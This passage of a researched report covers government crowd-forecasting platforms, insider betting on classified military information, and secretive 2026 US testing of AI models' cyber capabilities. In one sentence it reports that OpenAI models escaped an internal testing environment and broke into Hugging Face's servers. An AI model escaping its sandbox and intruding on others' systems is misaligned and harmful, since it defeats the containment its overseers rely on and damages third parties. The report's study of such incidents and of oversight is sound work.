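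The paper by Ciocca and colleagues doesn't provide independent confirmation, because it and the later study evidently share at least some interviews. Both draw on 25 interviews and include a nearly identical quotation about the value of allies' different assumptions.

Many interviewees thought one powerful sponsor could fix most of this. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a career incentive to supply it. Ten interviewees said the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should own a future platform, and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which had previously given up the market.

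### Should the next platform be classified?

Eighteen of the 25 had a view on whether a future platform should be classified. Three wanted only a classified one, six wanted both kinds and nine wanted only an unclassified one.

One supporter of a classified platform accepted that it would exclude people but feared that an open one would leak information. A participant might give away a secret in a comment, or just by moving a forecast from 10% to 90% overnight. A classified network also makes it harder for a hostile government to join and distort the results.

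Supporters of an unclassified platform expected it to attract more participants and more varied opinions. One called the classified market potentially too "myopic". An interviewee quoted by Ciocca and colleagues complained that officials "have been conditioned to think that classified info is gospel", and hoped an open platform would help change that. Officials could also share an open platform's forecasts more easily and invite allies to take part, an idea all the interviewees supported.

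Ciocca and colleagues recommended building both. They also preferred polls to markets, because a market can reward well-timed trades more than accurate judgment, and because polls are easier to explain to officials. One interviewee remembered "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified market. Polls also suit a small network, because nobody needs enough points to move a price.

The debate was mostly about secret evidence, and neither paper reports asking about questions with secret answers. An administrator who knows how many warheads Norland has may not be allowed to post the number on an unclassified site. Under the most popular option among the 18, such questions would have had to wait for declassification or go unresolved.

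If the agencies had both kinds of platform, they could run a good experiment by posting the same publicly checkable questions on each, using the same polling method and formula, and comparing the scores. That would avoid the main flaw in the 2015 case study, which compared a poll with a market. The two crowds would still differ in skill and effort, though, and outsiders could see from the public questions what interested the agencies.

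Forecasters would find it harder to explain their reasoning on a classified site than on an open one. Officials told both groups of researchers that they wanted to know the reasoning behind a number. But an analyst who puts a 90% chance on a missile test because of a report in a restricted compartment can post the number and usually not the reason, so the most useful explanations would often be missing.

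### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

Britain launched its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs it. That is the name of both a post and a team within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the assessments that go to Britain's senior intelligence committee.

Participants include civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, as well as officials from several allied countries. The site is an unclassified prediction poll, so they can log in from home or abroad. They forecast anonymously, which lets a junior data scientist contradict an ambassador. The site ranks them by accuracy, and the best can win virtual badges and branded notebooks.

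By April 2021, a year after its launch, Cosmic Bazaar had collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and the allied countries, according to The Economist. By November it had 19,000. Although the site was easier to access than the ICPM, only about 200 people forecast regularly in the first year. With 30 to 40 questions open at once, the first 10,000 forecasts averaged about 27 a day, or less than one per question.

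Forecasters may use only public information. That rule can stop them from quoting a secret report, but an analyst who read in one yesterday that an invasion has been called off will find it hard to forecast as if they hadn't. Because forecasters are anonymous, colleagues can't notice whose forecasts change suspiciously early. There is no public evidence that secret information has influenced forecasts in this way.

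Nobody appears to have published Cosmic Bazaar's rules for resolving questions or named the people who resolve them. The known questions include whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date, how far Arctic sea ice will shrink and how far covid-19 infections will fall. Public sources could resolve all of these, and presumably do. So although an intelligence body runs the tournament, it is not a known precedent for resolving questions on classified evidence.

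Cosmic Bazaar's published results are also limited. Charlie Edwards, who trains British intelligence analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so competitors were "incredibly accurate", but no Brier scores are public. Unlike the Good Judgment Project with its superforecasters, Cosmic Bazaar has not published evidence that the same people stay at the top on new questions.

British officials cite one success. In October 2020 the site asked about Mozambique, and the answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was higher than the government had thought. The forecasts turned out to be right and prompted other officials to look more closely. This is a good example of what a crowd can do while most analysts are busy with a pandemic, but it is a single case that officials picked afterwards. There is no published probability for it and no list of false alarms.

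Ciocca and colleagues asked whether Cosmic Bazaar was a model for success, and most of their evidence was its wide participation. It is unknown whether Cosmic Bazaar improved British intelligence assessments.

### INFER and the shared questions

The closest thing to an American counterpart began at Georgetown University as Foretell, a public site for forecasts about technology. *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) announced that the site had become part of INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a government-funded centre at the University of Maryland, ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company that had built Cosmic Bazaar's software. The foundation Open Philanthropy provided seed money.

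INFER (2023) announced in February 2023 that it and Cosmic Bazaar, which by then had 2,000 forecasters, would post identical questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. Each crowd would forecast on its own site, and the organisers would compare the results to look for disagreements and early warnings.

The design was promising because both groups were to answer the same questions in polls built on the same company's software. If the officials had done better using only public information, the likely reasons would have been expertise or effort, though secrets they could not ignore might also have helped.

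No comparison of the two crowds appears to be public. The topic closed on 1 January 2024, and INFER posted a leaderboard only for its own forecasters. Nobody in its top 20 forecast more than six of the questions, and seven of the 20 forecast just one. Six questions would have been far too few to show which crowd was better anyway, because a single surprise could have reversed the result.

INFER moved to the research organisation RAND in February 2024 and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025, RAND still described the initiative as aiming to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). It has since closed, and only a read-only archive remains, with no closing date listed.

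The final totals are 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, close to the ICPM's 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people by early 2018. These totals probably include forecasts from INFER and perhaps Foretell, since participants made only 32,565 forecasts in 2024. RAND scored 298 of the 409 published questions. Some of the other 111 may have been void, and others may still have been open when the platform shut down.

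Participants also wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts, so the platform met the demand for explanations, which the ICPM had not. The platform still closed, but its public archive shows how each scored question resolved and how the crowd's forecast moved beforehand. No similar record is public for the ICPM.

### What is still running in 2026

The joint questions ended in January 2024, and no later public evidence shows whether Cosmic Bazaar is still operating. It may well be, since a government has little need to advertise a tournament for officials.

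Public sources describe only plans for a new US classified platform. At a Perry World House conference in September 2021, Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting capability in 2022. Ciocca and colleagues describe this as a classified platform. They also expected two more INFER platforms that year, for participants from civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. No public source confirms that any of these opened. When INFER moved to RAND, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) wrote that INFER had hoped to add classified government sites "in the future".

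An undated ARLIS page describes a separate project, the Crowd Security and Intelligence Forecasting Tool, which was meant to collect probabilities from cleared experts across agencies and draw on a decade of lessons from the ICPM. As described, it is the ICPM's most direct successor, but there is no public evidence that it ever ran.

Outsiders have kept urging the intelligence agencies to use forecasting. In December 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published a memo on how crowd forecasting could help the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) explains to analysts how forecasting could fit into the methods they already use. Together with the lack of launches, these papers suggest that no classified platform is in wide use, although they would still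 be worth writing if one existed.

A small successor to the ICPM could exist without public knowledge, since the public learned about the ICPM because its sponsors allowed researchers to write about it. At least one classified tournament also ran outside the United States. A co-founder of Cultivate Labs told The Economist in 2021 that a European government, unnamed in the article, had run one on the company's software.

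Ciocca and colleagues' interviewees gave, on average, a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, or by about 2027 to 2032. INFER might already count as adoption under a loose definition, but a strict one would require a platform that analysts routinely use. If that platform is classified, the public may never learn that it was adopted.

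## Trading on classified information in public prediction markets

The ICPM rewarded its traders with points and kept its prices on a classified network. Commercial prediction markets pay real money and publish their prices, and some list questions about military operations that officials know about in advance. In 2026, prosecutors in the United States and Israel charged people with using military secrets to bet on Polymarket, a commercial market.

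### The Maduro bets

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In April the US government charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces master sergeant, with betting on the raid beforehand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he helped plan and carry out the operation and had access to classified information about it from around 8 December. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and placed about 13 "yes" bets on whether, by 31 January, US forces would be in Venezuela, Maduro would be out of power, the US would invade, or President Trump would invoke war powers.

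The indictment lists a stake of about $33,934, a profit of about $409,881 and a last bet on 2 January, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). The Justice Department's press release gives a stake of $33,034 and a last bet on 26 January, but the later date is presumably an error, since the raid was over by then.

A winning share pays $1, so Van Dyke's stake and profit together imply at least 443,815 winning shares, bought for an average of at most 7.6 cents each. Traders were therefore giving a chance of about 8% or less to events he allegedly knew were in preparation. His bets still carried some risk, because commanders could have postponed the raid into February, and a resolver might not have counted one night's operation as an invasion.

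Polymarket resolved the contracts on Maduro's removal and on US forces as "yes" after Trump announced the capture. It could do so from public news, even though the alleged insider's evidence was secret.

Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke withdrew most of the money the same day and sent most of his proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. After the press reported unusual trading, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to his email. Polymarket has said it flagged his trading to the authorities, according to *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

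Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, so no court has yet found that he used classified information. The charges carry a combined maximum of 60 years in prison, though any sentence could be much shorter. His lawyers have not explicitly conceded that he made the trades. One told a hearing that "all of this information was out there", and they may also argue that the military's policy on such bets was unclear. They also dispute the choice of court, and accused prosecutors of having no evidence linking the alleged crimes to New York in a letter described in ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

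The profit alone would be weak evidence against him. If 1,000 people each bought an 8-cent share in a different, unrelated market, about 80 should win by luck. His alleged role in the raid and his attempts to hide the account strengthen the case.

### The Israeli charges

On 12 February 2026 Israeli authorities announced charges, including bribery and obstruction of justice, against a military reservist and a civilian. The two are suspected of using information available to the reservist to bet on future military operations, according to AP's report of a joint statement by the defence ministry, the police and the security service Shin Bet. The Tel Aviv District Court unsealed the indictment at the request of the State Attorney's cyber division, according to Ynet's *IDF reservist, civilian charged with using state secrets to bet*. JNS's *Israelis indicted on charges of gambling using classified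 information* puts the alleged winnings at hundreds of thousands of shekels.

Less is public about this case than about Van Dyke's. Prosecutors had not identified the trades when NPR reported the charges (republished by Michigan Public as *Israel accuses two of using military secrets to place Polymarket bets*, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether the bets had moved a price. The military said no operational harm had occurred, according to CTech's *Israelis indicted over Polymarket betting using classified military intel*. That is hard to verify, because an enemy who noticed the trades would have no reason to say so.

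The alleged partnership also matters because a soldier who wants to sell a secret no longer needs a buyer with a use for it, such as a foreign spy. A civilian with no clearance can make money from the secret by betting on a prediction market.

### US law

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, filed a civil case against Van Dyke alongside the Justice Department's criminal one. Neither agency had previously alleged insider trading on a prediction market, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026).

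Commodities law has no general ban on trading with private information. A farmer who sells wheat futures knows more about the crop than the buyer does, and the market exists partly to serve that farmer. But the law does forbid trading on information obtained by fraud or used in breach of a duty. It also bars federal employees from trading for personal gain on what they learn at work, and bars anyone who steals government information from trading on it. These provisions on government information are known as the "Eddie Murphy rule", after an actor in *Trading Places*, a 1983 film about a stolen crop report. In March 2026 the CFTC's enforcement director called the idea that insider trading is allowed in prediction markets a "myth", according to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026).

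The CFTC's position depends on event contracts being swaps, a broad legal category of derivatives. Manatt's *The Van Dyke Enforcement Actions* noted after the charges that no court had directly decided whether all event contracts are swaps. Van Dyke's lawyers failed to have the case dismissed on this ground, but the question remains open for the trial, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026). If the contracts are not swaps, the three commodities charges will probably fail.

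The wire fraud charge raises a different problem because wire fraud has to deprive someone of property. Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* discusses whether confidential military information counts as property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not property. A secret finding about an AI model might resemble those plans if officials used it to decide how to regulate the model.

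The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a similar case involving a private company's secrets. A software engineer at a technology company was charged after allegedly using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket contracts about internet searches. An AI company employee who bet on an unpublished test result could face much the same accusation.

### Platform rules and new legislation

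Exchanges also police insider trading. One CFTC-registered exchange closed two cases against its members for allegedly trading on nonpublic information, and the CFTC followed with an advisory in February 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). After Van Dyke's arrest, Polymarket said it was increasing its internal monitoring, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). By August, it had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026).

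A ban on insiders is difficult to enforce if a platform doesn't know who its customers are. Van Dyke allegedly used a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, to reach Polymarket's offshore site. According to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, a rule that the CFTC completed in November will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting from 29 January 2027. This should help investigators after a suspicious trade but will do less to prevent one, because exchanges still won't know which classified files a trader has read.

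Congress has focused on banning certain contracts and certain bettors. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts on terrorism, assassination, an individual's death, war or US military operations. It was the first bill aimed at the industry to pass either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The bill still needs House approval and applies to CFTC-registered exchanges, according to *Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act on War and Death Contracts* (Tupikova, 2026). A law with that scope might not have kept the Maduro contracts off Polymarket's offshore site.

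Other bills would restrict who can bet. A bill from Congresswoman Maggie Goodlander would stop senior officials from using prediction markets (Dawson, *New bill aims to ban stock trading and prediction market betting*, 2026). The Stop Lawmakers From Predicting Act would bar members of Congress from betting on policy and elections (Revell, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*, 2026). A House committee advanced a partial ban in June (Roll Call, *House panel advances partial prediction market ban*, 2026). A ban limited to senior officials or lawmakers would not cover a master sergeant or an engineer who tests AI models for the government.

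### Accuracy and its costs

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1966 that insider trading in shares moves prices towards their correct value sooner. The same reasoning applies to prediction markets. If people who knew about the raid had pushed the price of the Maduro contract from 8 cents to 60 cents on 2 January, its Brier score for that day would have improved from about 0.85 to 0.16. Anyone with family or business in Caracas might have found the warning useful. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would count a contract's information value in its favour but would also weigh the risk from insiders. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* notes that the proposal treats war contracts as highly likely to be against the public interest.

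The alleged trades seem to have given the public very little of this benefit. An average price of 7.6 cents or less means the price implied a low probability through most of the buying. Insiders make the most money when the price reacts slowly, so they have good reason to trade quietly.

A more accurate price would also have been more dangerous, because Maduro's guards could read Polymarket and a jump to 60 cents would have warned them. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former securities regulator, told NPR that such bets signal a military's plans to its enemies and endanger its troops. In a statement reprinted by Mondo Visione, the CFTC likewise accused Van Dyke of putting service members at risk. His nondisclosure agreements also forbade him to reveal secrets by "conduct", which could plausibly include a large trade.

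Insiders may also be able to change the event they are betting on. Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen raises this danger in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*. A planner holding shares that expire on 31 January has a private reason to oppose a delay until February, even if waiting would be safer for the troops. There is no public evidence that this happened in the Maduro raid.

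Insiders' profits come from other traders, who may eventually leave. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom described the mechanism in 1985. In a simple version, yes and no are equally likely, insiders place a fraction m of all orders, and everyone else buys or sells at random. A dealer who wants to break even must then charge

(1 + m) / 2

for a yes share. With 10% insiders the price is 55 cents, and with 40% it is 70 cents. An ordinary trader who pays 70 cents for a share worth 50 cents on average will soon stop trading. That raises the insiders' fraction of orders and pushes the price further from 50 cents, until only insiders want to trade.

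Manne's argument is much stronger for facts that can safely come out early, such as a company's poor sales. Trading on a military secret makes the price more accurate by revealing information that can get people killed.

### A market on a classified AI test

Suppose people can bet in a public market on whether the US government will announce by 30 June that a particular AI model has passed a classified government threshold for cyber capability. Testers, officials and some of the developer's staff would know the test result before anyone else.

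Their trades could make the price more misleading about the model itself. Suppose outsiders see a 60% chance that the model passes the threshold and a 50% chance that officials would announce it if it did, so a "yes" share costs 30 cents. A tester who knows that the model passed and that officials have decided to keep this secret would buy "no" shares, and the "yes" price might fall to 2 cents. The price would then forecast the announcement very accurately, but many people would take it as evidence that the model was harmless, even though the tester knew otherwise. The Maduro contracts did not have this problem because nobody could have hidden the capture of a president for long.

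If officials did intend to announce the result, insider buying could reveal it too early. Attackers who saw the price jump from 30 to 90 cents would learn which model was worth stealing or misusing, perhaps before its developer had finished adding safeguards. Once people expected insiders to trade, they would also take a steady price as a sign that nothing had been found.

A single insider might also find it easier to change the outcome of a test than of a military operation. A tester holding "yes" shares could push a borderline result over the threshold, and an employee of the developer holding "no" shares could delay handing over the model until after the deadline.

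The DEATH BETS Act's list of banned subjects does not include AI tests. The Eddie Murphy rule would probably cover a government tester who traded on the result, if the contracts are swaps, but a prosecution months later could not undo the leak.

A platform that used points, as the ICPM did, would remove the financial motive. A real-money market would be safer if it stopped trading before the government began its test. Even then, the developer's staff would keep some advantage, since they could have run similar tests themselves.

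## Classified US government testing of AI models in 2026

Two parts of the US government lead the testing of AI models for national security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under agreements with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads a separate classified process created by Executive Order 14409. Much of the public information describes how officials set up this testing, with very little about what they found.

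### What CAISI tests

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main point of contact for AI companies. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

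Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have fewer safeguards, or none. This matters because a refusal reveals little about whether a model could do the task. If a model refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks and completes the other five, it might be able to complete anywhere from five to all 100.

Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements "support testing in classified environments", which presumably means evaluators can use secret material, such as details of an unpatched software flaw. The announcement doesn't list the models tested or give the number of classified tests. Commerce later removed a page about the agreements from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

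CAISI also lost two leaders by July. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce secretary that one had lasted four days in April and that the next, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an AP story published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026).

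### The June halt and what came after it

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Three weeks later Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible", in a letter reprinted in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

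CAISI published two assessments in July, both of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. CAISI also assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, working with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Kimi K3 assessment is a good example of what the government can release without apparent harm.

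In one test in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to build a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The other test simulated a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5.

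Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Neither test measured uplift, because no human attackers tried the same tasks with and without the model.

The pause may have ended by July, or it may never have applied to Chinese models. No comparable report on a new US model appears to have followed, but the Kimi K3 assessment shows how well the best US models hack when testers disable their safeguards. A ban on reports about US models would therefore not have kept all their results secret.

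CAISSI's latest public model assessment appears to be the one of Kimi K3, last updated on 12 August. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An AP story that month, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. That seems right for model results, but the uplift draft shows it is too broad for methods.

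Britain's AISI could have filled some of the gap, but it may be losing access too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites September reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The White House issued the order on 2 June. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to build the testing system: the Treasury secretary, the NSA director (acting for the Secretary of War) and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but Commerce did not share their authority.

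Their first task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't include a score, a sample task or any other definition of the term.

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others. This wording is ambiguous because the only determination mentioned up to that point is the choice of threshold. On a narrow reading, the NSA director sets the threshold and someone else could apply it to individual models. The next paragraph refers only to developers engaging "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies. *Trump's AI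 Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, attributes the "final determination" to the NSA director, and critics generally understand the order the same way.

The benchmarking process is classified, but the order has no rule on whether a model's designation is also classified. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model had passed the threshold. Whether it could announce this would presumably depend on the nondisclosure terms it had accepted.

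The officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government's early access to a model lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. News reports usually describe this as up to 30 days before the model's release, but the public may wait much longer. If a developer gave a model to the government on 1 March, to trusted partners on 31 March and to everyone on 15 May, the public would get it 75 days after the government did, although the government's early access period covered only the first 30.

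Under Section 3, none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence either. But developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. In practice, the NSA can test any public model but normally needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

The government has other ways to hold back a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office sent Anthropic a directive, and within ninety minutes the public had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Anthropic could then offer Mythos 5 only to trusted partners until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. These events took place before officials had finished the framework and under a different legal power, so they are not evidence that either model passed the classified threshold.

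### A framework that companies could not photograph

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but declined to describe it. The official added that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that there were also no details on what the tests would measure or how the government would report results.

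Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources briefed on White House meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered frontier model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the last two criteria are not clearly defined. During the review, developers would have to store the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to those they planned to release.

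Open models, which anyone can download, cannot be designated as covered frontier models. If the reports are right, Kimi K3 could never be designated, however good it is at hacking, so the lack of a designation is not evidence that a model is weak.

Industry representatives had received a draft of the framework and sent back changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, so they were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

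### The lawsuit and the Vaughn index

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask federal agencies for records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the system, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same executive order had created.

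The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld 30 records (60 pages) in full and attached a Vaughn index.

A Vaughn index is a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision on FOIA cases. These cases were unfair to requesters, who can hardly argue for the release of documents they haven't seen, and judges have little time to read every page. The agency therefore has to list the records, usually with dates, lengths and descriptions, and cite a legal exemption for each. The requester can then challenge particular entries, and the judge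 can read the disputed records in private.

The most detailed account of this index is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; another secrecy law; internal deliberation or legal privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal privilege |
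| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; another secrecy law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. If the remark was accurate, someone must have classified at least part of the framework afterwards. The 2009 classification order allows this even after a FOIA request, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. The remark may instead have been careless.

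In its letter, the government warns of "grave damage" to national security. This wording matches neither the order's standard for Secret information ("serious" damage) nor its standard for Top Secret information ("exceptionally grave" damage). Officials had also already discussed the text with company staff, who would all have needed clearances if it was classified at the time.

The claim of internal deliberation also looks weak for the framework itself, because that protection normally covers drafts and advice, not finished policies. However, the same exemption covers some communications with the president, including final ones, and the account of the index doesn't specify which part of the exemption the government relied on for this document. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

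The index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", so officials were evidently treating at least one model as covered. The first message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. It may concern the restoration of Mythos 5, or a private agreement that OpenAI had reportedly made in late June to limit distribution of its latest models. The index does not name the models. It also doesn't show whether the NSA had run its test on any of them, or whether officials were using "covered" more loosely.

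### Refusing to confirm or deny

A Vaughn index requires the agency to admit that records exist. When that admission would reveal a secret, the agency can refuse to say whether it has any. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist later asked for records of the agency's attempts to suppress the story, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

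The government did not respond to Protect Democracy in this way, probably because it had already announced that the framework existed. But if someone requested "the NSA's assessment of model X", either a list of withheld pages or an answer of "no records" would reveal whether the NSA had tested the model.

A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, protects the secret only if the agency gives it whether or not it has records. If the agency truthfully answered "no records" whenever it had not tested a model, every refusal would reveal that it had, just as publishing every reassuring result would reveal the alarming ones. A consistently used Glomar response reveals nothing, so a forecaster who receives one should not change their probability. No Glomar response about an AI model's test results appears to be public.

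### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Officials have given few detailed reasons for the secrecy. The most specific one in the October index is that they derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Another plausible reason, which Bot Mutiny's account does not mention, is that attackers could use a published list to identify organisations that hold a powerful model unavailable to the public.

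Secrecy is much easier to defend for the benchmark, which developers could game if it were public, than for the rules on how developers apply or how officials choose partners. Protect Democracy limited its lawsuit to those rules, which makes its case stronger. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who also objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

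Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy slows safety research. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. Those researchers cannot find out whether the government tests for the same kind of failure, so they may be duplicating its work or missing something it already knows.

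Another objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. If it designated two models in August and none in December, outsiders could not tell whether the newer models were weaker or the NSA had raised its threshold. The agency also has its own interests, because it breaks into foreign networks and could benefit from having a capable hacking model before anyone else does. There is no public evidence that this has influenced a designation.

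The government's best answer is that few organisations know as much about real cyberattacks as the NSA. Budd praised its expertise even while asking, in the same letter, for CAISI to publish. The order also requires the director to consult other officials, and Axios' sources expected several parts of the administration to take part in reviews. But the director does not need those officials' consent, and they all work for the same president.

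Some critics want a civilian agency in charge. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who argues that oversight belongs where it can be "seen and questioned". CAISI is a civilian body, and officials reportedly still told it to stop publishing, which suggests that civilian control would not be enough. A legal duty to publish at least the number of models tested and designated would probably do more. So would an auditor with a security clearance who could recheck a sample of designations, as someone could for Canada's intelligence forecasts.

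### Biological and chemical testing

The order's benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities. The framework may be broader, though outsiders can't confirm this without its text. The definition Axios reported refers to "national security risks", which could include help with biological or chemical weapons.

CAISI's May agreements cover national security risks in general and allow classified testing, so the tests could also include biology and chemistry. Whether CAISI has run classified tests in either field is not public.

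The unclassified evidence is limited. CAISI's July assessment found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US comparison models. This finding does not show whether the answers would help someone make a pathogen. GLM-5.2 is also an open model, so anyone running their own copy can get around its safeguards.

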